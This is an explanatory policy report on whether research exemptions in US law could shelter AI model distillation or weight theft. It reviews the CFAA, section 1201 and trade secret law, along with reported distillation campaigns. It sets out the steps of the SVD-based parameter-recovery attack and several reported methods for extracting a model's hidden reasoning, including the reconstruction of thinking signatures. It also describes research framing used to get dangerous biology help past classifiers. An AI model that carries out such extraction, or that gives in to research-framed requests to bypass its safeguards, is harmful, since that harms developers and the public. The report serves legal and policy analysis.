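# Research exemptions for AI models and the risk that they shelter distillation or theft of weights

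## What would a research exemption allow, and how could it be abused?

A research exemption lets researchers do something for research that the law would otherwise forbid. US copyright law already has a few, including one for people who test computer systems for security flaws. Proposals to give artificial intelligence (AI) models stronger legal protection usually include a request for another exemption, so that outsiders can keep checking the models for dangerous or biased behaviour. The objection is that a competitor or a foreign state could copy a model's abilities and call the copying research. How serious this risk is depends on what someone can take from a model and which ways of taking it the law forbids.

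A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get an answer back without exposing the weights.

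### Three routes out

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a small firm has a student model that writes passable code but misses security flaws. The firm prepares 50,000 prompts, each containing a piece of code and the question of whether it is safe. One piece copies a user's name into a 16-byte space without checking the length, and the teacher outputs a warning that a longer name will overwrite neighbouring memory, along with a corrected line. Another builds a database query from whatever a visitor typed, and the teacher outputs an explanation of how a visitor could insert a command. A third is harmless, and the teacher outputs that nothing needs fixing. The firm stores the prompts and answers, and a training program runs the student on each prompt and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. After enough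 rounds, the student catches flaws in code that was not among the prompts, without the firm ever having seen the teacher's weights.

A rival can use a model's answers for training in other ways too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers who use a stronger model to clean their training data, or to grade their own model's attempts at hard problems so that it learns which strategies work. They may also try to extract the stronger model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many US companies hide from customers.

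Distillation produces a different model, improved in the skills that the prompts targeted. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, told the senators that distillation cannot take a model wholesale. It lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much that helps. CNAS thinks it helps a lot, largely because competent firms put so much effort into it, but concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

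Distillation is a common technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and Toner describes distillation by academics as widely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial rival. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, calls it an industry standard and says that his institute's own Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models. Developers object to unauthorised distillation, which means distilling a closed model against its owner's terms or access limits. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a survey of attacks, distinguishes accepted distillation from "model extraction" by "intent and legitimacy". That distinction would be difficult to use in law because neither can be seen in the data.

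In parameter recovery, an attacker works out some of a model's actual weights from its answers. The best-known demonstration is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024). A language model's last step multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix **W** to produce a score for each of the *l* words or word-pieces that might come next. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of **W**. In the LLaMA models, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. Because *l* is so much larger than *h*, an attacker who gathers score lists for random prompts will find that, after *h* of them, each further list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals *h*, the model's width. The attacker then stacks the lists into a matrix **Q** and applies the singular value decomposition, **Q** = **UΣV**ᵀ. The product **UΣ** equals **W**,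 the model's last layer, multiplied by some unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Commercial APIs did not return full score lists, so the team reconstructed them from the few probabilities the APIs did return and a setting that let customers make chosen words more or less likely. For under $20, it extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and it estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack reveals a model's exact width and one of its many layers, which is not enough to run the model. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand, and the team deleted the data. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

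Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weight files out of the developer's or a device's storage. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes. Whoever gets it has all of the model's capabilities, and can modify the model at will, without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, notes that a competitor can serve the stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost.

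### What existing law forbids

Stealing a model's weights is plainly illegal. Current US law restricts distillation less than the word "theft" suggests, and most of the restrictions concern how the distiller gained access to the model.

In practice, the first constraint on researchers is contractual. Large developers' terms of service generally bar customers from using answers to build a competing model, though Lambert notes that the companies have largely not enforced this clause. The terms also affect safety testers. In the record of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), researchers complained of terms that prohibit bypassing safety mechanisms and limit the number of queries, and said they feared account suspensions and lawsuits. A statutory exemption would not by itself solve this problem. At the Office's hearing, a lawyer for opponents of the proposed exemption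 said that the Office has no power to free researchers from contract liability.

The main anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation or by "exceed[ing] authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, ruling that a police sergeant had not violated it when he used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. Under Justice Barrett's opinion, liability depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether the person was allowed to enter the system, or the relevant part of it. A bad motive for obtaining information the person was allowed to obtain does not count. Barrett wrote that a broader reading would make it a crime to break a website's terms of service, for example by using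 a pseudonym on Facebook.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) concludes that a customer who sends prompts through an honest account and trains a rival model on the answers probably commits no offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But providers often cut off accounts whose traffic looks like distillation, and coming back through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies could bring civil and even criminal liability. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials to get past the authentication gate of a public state website. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud.

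*Cuomo* does not settle every case of a false name, though. Its defendants used real people's credentials to reach protected records, whereas a distiller who signs up under an invented name and pays the bill looks more like Barrett's Facebook user. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that *Van Buren* leaves open how a wrongdoer must bypass an access restriction. The case is stronger against a customer who returns after a ban, because the provider has already revoked that customer's access. A developer who sues must also prove "damage" or "loss", and Barrett read those terms as aimed at technological harm such as corrupted files, so a shrinking lead over a competitor fits them poorly.

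Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, lets the Librarian of Congress grant three-year exemptions, and in 2024 researchers sought one for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The Register of Copyrights recommended refusal. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own hosted platforms, and that the research probably did not fall under section 1201 at all. According to an advocacy group that had pressed for this clarification, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, three common techniques do not by themselves violate the section: jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get past a model's safeguards), opening new accounts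 after a ban, and evading rate limits. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore be harmless under section 1201 but risky under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The reasoning applies to a technique regardless of who uses it, so it helps someone distilling a model as much as someone testing it.

Trade secret law requires both a secret and a wrongful way of getting it. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have value because others do not know it. "Improper means" include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by examining it. The archived U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* therefore tells prosecutors to establish how the defendant got the secret, since it is no defence that the secret could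 have been reverse-engineered. A stolen weight file meets both requirements. A model's ordinary answers are not secret because, as Sokhansanj observes, the developer gives them to anyone with an account. Using false credentials to get those answers counts as improper means, but the answers are still not secret.

The strongest precedent for treating distillation as trade secret misappropriation is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because it involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. His view also rests on the premise that there is no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. CNAS is more concerned about this, and cites a Google report of a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to target chains of thought.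 An attempt does not show that distillers obtained the reasoning, but a successful one would make the trade secret claim look much stronger.

Copyright and patents add little protection against distillation. Distillation doesn't copy software code, text without sufficient human authorship gets no copyright, and training on a model's answers does not by itself use anyone's patented method.

### The same queries for two purposes

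A research exemption would change little today for someone who only sends prompts under their own name. Testers and copiers both risk a closed account and a contract claim, but neither needs an exemption to avoid criminal liability. That would change if a legislature made it unlawful to extract a model's capabilities through its answers. Proposals to treat distillation as theft move in that direction, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, a House bill on foreign extraction, is part of the same effort. A tester who collects 50,000 answers would then need the exemption to work at all, and a copier would have a new reason to claim it falsely. Both effects would grow with the scope of the new protection.

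A safety institute that wanted to know whether the teacher model helps attackers find flaws could send it the same 50,000 scraps of code as the firm and store the same answers. When the last answer arrives, the two organisations hold identical files. They differ in why they asked and in what they will do next. The institute will score the answers and publish a failure rate, while the firm will train its product on them. Nothing in the file prevents the institute from training a product on the answers a year later, or from selling them to the firm.

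Researchers may also have good reason to train a student model, so training one does not identify a copier. Sokhansanj wants a US government centre to study whether distillation transfers dangerous capabilities or strips out safeguards, and the direct way to find out is to distil a model and test the student. A copier differs from a researcher in later using the student to compete with the teacher or serve a hostile state, but that use may be discovered long after the queries, or never.

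If a researcher and someone distilling a model send the same queries, a rule that looks only at the queries has to allow both or stop both. A research exemption must therefore depend on the user's purpose or later conduct, and the CFAA has already moved away from purpose. Its 1984 forerunner covered people who used their access for purposes beyond their authorisation. Congress later removed the reference to purpose, and Justice Barrett counted the deletion against the Government in Van Buren.

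Theft of weight files is much easier to exclude from an exemption than distillation. A thief has to break into a system, corrupt an employee or abuse a login, and none of these resembles a test of the model's behaviour. The exemption can therefore cover queries through an interface the researcher is allowed to use, and exclude entering storage or copying weights. This would not hinder researchers who test behaviour, because they don't need the weight files. Those who study the security of the storage can work at the owner's invitation, as in the commissioned break-in tests that CNAS recommends to the industry.

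The exclusion is less clear-cut for an encrypted model on a device the researcher has bought, because getting at the weights may be the research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security. The exclusion is also less clear-cut for parameter recovery, which yields real weights without any intrusion. Carlini and colleagues had to extract the last layers of OpenAI's models to show that it could be done, and a thief could have sent the same queries. Unlike a thief, they had OpenAI's agreement and deleted what they took.

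## Has anyone extracted a model under a research label?

There is little public evidence that people have posed as researchers to copy models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has listed security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploit to open fraudulent accounts. It has not said how many accounts were opened this way, or whether any belonged to the Chinese firms it accuses of distilling Claude.

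Someone copying a model might tell a company that the work is research to get an account, tell the model the same to get an answer, or tell a court to escape liability. Each claim requires a different lie and leaves different evidence.

### Claims made to get an account

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

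Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The labs therefore used proxy services that resell access through large pools of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fit its public product roadmap. The post is Anthropic's own detailed account and includes none of the underlying records. Anthropic also had a policy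 interest, since it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips.

Near the end, in a list of countermeasures, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". It gave no breakdown by pathway, so security researchers' accounts could have been a third of the fakes or a handful. It also didn't say which labs had used these pathways, though it did say that Moonshot's hundreds of accounts spanned "multiple access pathways". Some of those who abused the research programmes may have had no interest in distillation.

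Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which followed in September, covers seven Chinese labs and much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
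| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it did not need its own accounts. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to harvest the reseller's customers' exchanges. The other labs relied on proxy services that opened accounts with false identities, fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

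The September report on distillation does not mention research accounts. The tighter checks may have closed that route, or it may never have mattered much to the big campaigns. A lab that needs thousands of accounts can probably get stolen payment cards more easily than it can come up with plausible research projects.

The US government has since made its own accusations. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. He described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before publication.

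On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese firms. It repeated the claim about Fable and, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, listed Fable as one of 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled. Anthropic's September chapter on Moonshot does not mention Fable and describes traffic that went mostly to its Opus models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, so the advisory is not wholly independent of the companies' claims.

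The agencies thought the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government aware[ness]", in the words of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. The tactics it lists are spreading requests over many accounts and platforms, going through cloud providers and resellers, and using proxies. All of these hide who is sending the requests, and none requires claiming to be a researcher.

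OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and traced a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot. Google has documented similar activity, but CNAS notes that Google did not identify the actors.

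The Chinese side does not appeal to research in its replies either. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese Embassy in Washington also denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. In private, though, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

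### Distillation published as research

Some Chinese researchers have distilled American models and said so in their papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, gives examples. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to translate and process the answers into 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers published a study that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. In February 2026 university researchers and employees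 of the delivery company Meituan presented a way to use GPT-4o to prepare smaller models that coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

Nothing suggests that these researchers lied about their work. But the Shanghai team improved Qwen, a model owned by Alibaba, which competes with OpenAI and which Anthropic later accused of the largest campaign against Claude. It is debatable whether a university's retrained copy of Qwen counts as a rival under OpenAI's terms, which also allow certain exceptions. Alibaba's own study is a harder case, because the company that did the research also sells the product.

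An exemption that required only that the work be genuine research would probably have covered the Shanghai study and might have covered Alibaba's. An honest research label could be harder for a legislature to deal with than a false one, because there is no lie to expose. Still, Reuters did not show that data from these studies ended up in commercial models.

### Claims made to a model

Commercial models refuse some requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. A user who gives research as the reason for a request may get help that they would not get by asking bluntly. The clearest recent examples come from biology and concern dangerous knowledge rather than the copying of a model.

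Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which researchers or their suppliers got around the company's regional restrictions and used Claude on projects that could be used for medicine or weapons. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through. In another, a researcher on a national programme told Claude to describe a toxin and a viral protein vaguely in progress reports.

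Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". But it also calls the people in these cases working scientists and says it is not asserting that they intended harm. They hid where they were and sometimes what they were working on, but they do seem to have been doing research.

The tricks Anthropic describes in the distillation campaigns are mostly technical. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Alibaba made Claude put its reasoning into the visible text by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. The one sample prompt in the February post describes Claude as an expert data analyst and contains no claim about safety or research.

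One lab was more systematic. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the hidden reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign. A security team could run the same experiment to test how well Claude's reasoning is protected.

Zhipu came closest to copying a model by way of security research. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, it used public data on software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Such challenges are normally used to train security teams and to measure what models can do. Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking requests made the attack less effective. It then had another American company's top model solve the challenges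 so that it could distil the solutions, and used Anthropic's less capable Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results.

Anthropic does not report that Zhipu posed as a tester. Zhipu may not have needed to, because the tasks already looked like security work. According to Ruberry, Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking ability. It is unknown how much of that ability came from the distilled solutions.

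### Claims made to a court

Neither Sokhansanj's survey of the legal claims against distillers nor Anthropic's two reports mention a defendant who has pleaded a research exemption. Defendants have had few occasions to plead one. IBTimes UK points out that the allegations against the Chinese labs mainly concern breaches of service agreements, and that no court has established them. Sokhansanj describes one recent suit in which a company claimed that jailbreaking its model was trade secret misappropriation, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. A US defendant would also have had trouble finding a suitable exemption, because the Register of Copyrights recommended against the one that AI researchers sought in 2024.

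Copiers may soon have more reason to look for a defence. As of July, Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic claimed in a September report that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Claude returns a "thinking signature" instead of its raw reasoning, and Anthropic's system uses this reference to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says both companies saved signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the signatures back into the full text.

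If Anthropic is right, the two labs bypassed a technical control to take information the company was keeping secret, and a trade secret claim would have a real chance. A defendant might well want to call the attack security testing, which would have some basis because researchers such as Carlini and colleagues do probe commercial interfaces for leaks.

Some criminals already have real credentials as security researchers, or claim to. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected member of the ShinyHunters extortion group who claimed to have received bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The hacker had broken into and extorted both companies. If the companies did pay these bounties, the hacker could show a court a record of legitimate disclosures to the victims.

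### What foreign and domestic copiers would gain

A research exemption would have done little for the Chinese labs in these campaigns. They were barred from Claude and got in by fraud, which an exemption for honest testing would not excuse. They were also largely beyond the reach of US courts, so they had little need for a legal defence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that they benefit substantially from distillation and lose little by it.

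The U.S. government is considering penalties that it can impose without winning a lawsuit, including financial sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list that restricts exports to the foreign firms on it. According to Just Security, officials base these decisions on undisclosed records that often include classified intelligence. Unless Congress wrote a research exception into the sanctions, a lab would have nowhere to claim one.

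An exemption could still help a foreign copier indirectly. The sanction these labs routinely face is account closure, and some researchers want protection from it. Suppose the law required a company to keep an account open while it investigated a claim of research. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all of those accounts had made such a claim, a week's delay at that rate would have allowed about 20 million exchanges, more than Anthropic counted in the three February campaigns combined. A legal defence for researchers avoids this problem if the company can still ban accounts before the claim is resolved.

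Resellers could also benefit from a research exemption. One platform in Anthropic's biology cases served dozens of life scientists and sent their requests through infrastructure in the United States. If a US court had jurisdiction over such a company, the company could point to the genuine researchers among its customers, even if it also sold their transcripts to a lab.

A broad exemption in US law might also hurt diplomacy a little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be an option when covert distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft", and the Chinese officials in Chengdu offered to act on the same condition. The exemption would let those officials argue that much of what their companies do does not cross that line.

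Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI, a domestic competitor of OpenAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", which is much the same defence as the Chinese officials gave. Musk did not call it research, and he had little reason to under present law, since the obvious claim against xAI is breach of terms that developers rarely enforce.

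But xAI is an American company that OpenAI can sue. It has assets to lose, and a court could order it to hand over its training records or stop using the data. An exemption that overrode the terms of service would take away OpenAI's most obvious claim, and it would matter even more if Congress made distillation unlawful. A company like xAI could use the exemption to query a rival's model under its own name, without fake accounts or stolen cards. Like any large developer, it could point to staff who really do test rival models.

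The amount of data a domestic copier needs may also be small enough to pass for research. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure may have been close to what Musk says every AI company does. That now looks wrong about DeepSeek, to which Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks, but it may still be about right as a guess at ordinary industry practice. The Shanghai researchers needed only 10,750 examples for their study, and a serious safety evaluation could easily collect that many answers.

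The copier with the most to gain from an exemption is therefore a domestic competitor, while the case for stronger protection rests mainly on foreign ones. Distillation by xAI reduces OpenAI's lead but does not give American capabilities to a foreign military. Sokhansanj thinks such commercial losses do not justify excessive limits on distillation, since the leading developers themselves built on open-source software and other people's published work. A legislature that agreed with him could accept some abuse by domestic firms in order to protect testers. A legislature that wanted to give developers a property right in their models' answers could not accept that abuse as easily, because the firms best placed to abuse the exemption would be the ones it most wanted to restrain.

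## What conditions do security-research exemptions impose?

US copyright law has two permanent exemptions for people who break digital locks to study them, and a temporary one that the Librarian of Congress first adopted in 2015 and has renewed every three years since. Under the permanent exemptions, researchers are expected to seek permission, and whether they reported their findings is a factor in both. The temporary exemption has lost several of its limits since 2015 and has never required disclosure. All three arise under section 1201 of the Copyright Act, so they excuse only circumvention, which is the breaking of digital locks that the section forbids.

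### Encryption research and security testing

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 because cheap, near-perfect digital copies threatened piracy on a previously unimaginable scale. At the time, the person most likely to misuse a research exemption was a pirate posing as a cryptographer, and the conditions in the two permanent exemptions suit that kind of case.

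Section 1201(g) covers encryption research, meaning work to find and analyse flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works. The research must aim to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and must need to break the encryption to do the research. The researcher must also have made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand, but the exemption can still apply if the owner refuses. Anyone who infringes copyright or breaks another law in the process, including the CFAA, loses the exemption.

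A court then weighs several factors, none of which is decisive:

- **Publication.** The court compares publication "reasonably calculated to advance the state of knowledge" with publication that helps people infringe copyright or breach security.
- **Background.** It considers whether the researcher studies, works in, or has training or experience in encryption.
- **Notice.** It considers whether the researcher gave the copyright owner the findings and documentation, and when.

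An amateur who reported a flaw promptly might therefore qualify, while a professor who sold a cracking tool might not.

A federal court in New York applied these factors in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000). The defendants had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on the website of the hacker magazine *2600*, and they claimed the encryption-research exemption. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the claim because they had made the program available to anyone, had made no effort to give the results to the film studios, and had not tried to get permission. He could decide this from their public conduct, without determining their intent. Someone distilling a model is harder to catch this way, because they can keep the model's answers on a private server.

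Section 1201(g) would cover little AI research. It applies only to published works, and a developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access through an API has probably not published them. An encrypted model inside a phone app is a better fit, but the research must still be about the encryption, so the exemption would not cover someone who decrypts the model to check it for racial bias.

Section 1201(j) covers security testing, which means accessing a computer, system or network with the authorisation of its owner or operator, solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The tester must also obey other laws. A court considers whether the tester used the findings solely to promote the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer. It also considers whether the tester kept the findings in a way that does not help others infringe copyright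 or break other laws.

Section 1201(j)'s authorisation condition would stop most copiers, since a competitor would have to ask its rival for permission. OpenAI's agreement with Carlini and colleagues is the sort of permission the condition requires. But the condition also excludes independent testers whom the company turns down, and a company has most reason to turn down those likely to embarrass it.

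The factor on findings comes close to a use limit, because training a rival model does nothing for the security of the system's owner. But the factor treats promoting the owner's security and sharing findings with the developer as alternatives, joined by "or". A tester who sent the developer every finding and then trained a student model on the same answers could therefore argue that sharing them was enough. A court might well reject that argument, since it can weigh other factors too.

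### The temporary exemption and its shrinking limits

The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office. An exemption must cover "a particular class of works", which seems to leave little room for conditions on behaviour. But the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) relies on the Office's 2006 position that it can narrow a class by reference to "the use or user" to limit an exemption's bad effects. This is how copyright exemptions came to include purpose and harm-avoidance requirements.

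In the same year the Librarian allowed researchers to examine music CDs whose copy protection opened security holes in customers' computers. A general exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015, but it covered only consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices that no patient was using. Researchers had to wait a year before starting, except on voting machines. They had to work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm, and they lost the exemption if they broke any other law.

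In 2018 the Librarian of Congress removed the list of devices, so the exemption now applies to computer programs generally. The research environment no longer has to be "controlled", but it must still be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The 2018 changes also let researchers work on somebody else's computer system with the owner's or operator's authorisation.

In 2021 the Librarian of Congress dropped the condition that research not violate other laws. Until then, a researcher who violated the CFAA would also have lost the copyright exemption and could have faced two claims for one act. Such a violation no longer removes the exemption, but under the regulation the exemption is still no defence to claims under other laws. The Librarian renewed this wording unchanged in 2024.

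Security researchers had also asked the Office in 2018 to drop the limits on purpose and later use. They worried that teaching or academic discussion might fall outside them. The Office kept both limits, and a researcher today has to meet these conditions:

- The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs, or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the system.
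- The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The environment must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The information must be used primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or of the people who use them.
- Nobody may use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

For AI, the first condition matters most. Claude and GPT models run on servers that belong to their developers or to cloud companies, so a tester would need authorisation to break a technical lock on them. A paying customer has permission to send prompts, but that hardly amounts to permission to break the provider's access controls. The exemption therefore gives very little protection to an independent tester of a hosted model or to someone trying to copy one.

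Someone who buys a phone with an encrypted model on it has lawfully acquired the device. The buyer could therefore break the encryption to look for a security flaw without asking the developer, and would then have the weights. The temporary exemption is most open to abuse in this case. It is uncertain, however, whether a file of weights counts as a computer program, since it consists mostly of numbers that other software uses.

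The later conditions only partly deal with this. Someone who trains a competing product on the weights is not using the information primarily for security. But "primarily" allows some other use, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to delete anything. The ban on facilitating infringement would matter if the developer holds copyright in the weights, which is unclear. It would matter less for training on a model's answers, since those usually aren't protected by copyright.

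The temporary exemption omits several of the conditions in section 1201(g). It does not consider training or experience, and a researcher who owns the device need not seek permission or report to anyone. An employee of a rival developer is as eligible as a professor. This is reasonable for ordinary security work, because some of the best people in the field work for competitors or have no formal training. But it makes the exemption depend heavily on purpose and later use, which are hard to observe.

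The temporary exemption lets researchers circumvent access controls but, unlike the permanent exemptions, does not let them share circumvention tools. Section 1201 bans supplying such tools, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban. Congress did allow sharing in the permanent exemptions. Under section 1201(g), for instance, a researcher may give a tool to a collaborator or to someone checking the results. The lack of a similar permission in the temporary exemption limits how far one person's research can help other people copy.

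### How federal prosecutors treat research

None of these exemptions excuses a violation of the CFAA, so researchers also depend on how prosecutors enforce that Act. In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research largely from the copyright exemption, including the requirement to avoid harm and the expectation that the findings will primarily serve security or safety.

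However, the Department added online services to the definition. Its policy is therefore more useful than the copyright exemption to someone testing a hosted model, who usually has no device to own. The policy also has no list of approved researchers and no fixed deadline for disclosure.

The protection is also weaker because state prosecutors do not have to follow the policy, companies can still sue, and the Department can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. An investigation may be more dangerous than a civil claim for a company that copied a model, since prosecutors can seek its training records before deciding whether to believe that it was doing research.

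### The attempt to cover AI

The existing exemption covers security flaws, and bias, such as a model giving worse advice to women than to men, is not obviously a security flaw. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that the exemption would also have covered sharing findings, methods and "techniques for exposing and addressing bias". By the time the Register made her recommendation, the proposal had broadened from bias to "good-faith" research into AI trustworthiness.

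Security researchers normally share their techniques, which helps other testers repeat the work. Sharing could also help someone copy a model if the technique shows how to get hidden information out of it. The proposal would have needed conditions that addressed both uses. Even then, the Librarian could not have authorised every form of sharing, because of the ban on supplying tools.

The Justice Department sent the Copyright Office a letter on 15 April 2024, two days before the hearing on the proposal. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Department and the Copyright Office confirmed that the law leaves a gap in protection for AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, went further and supported enabling AI trustworthiness research, which it listed among the activities that copyright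 law should not hinder.

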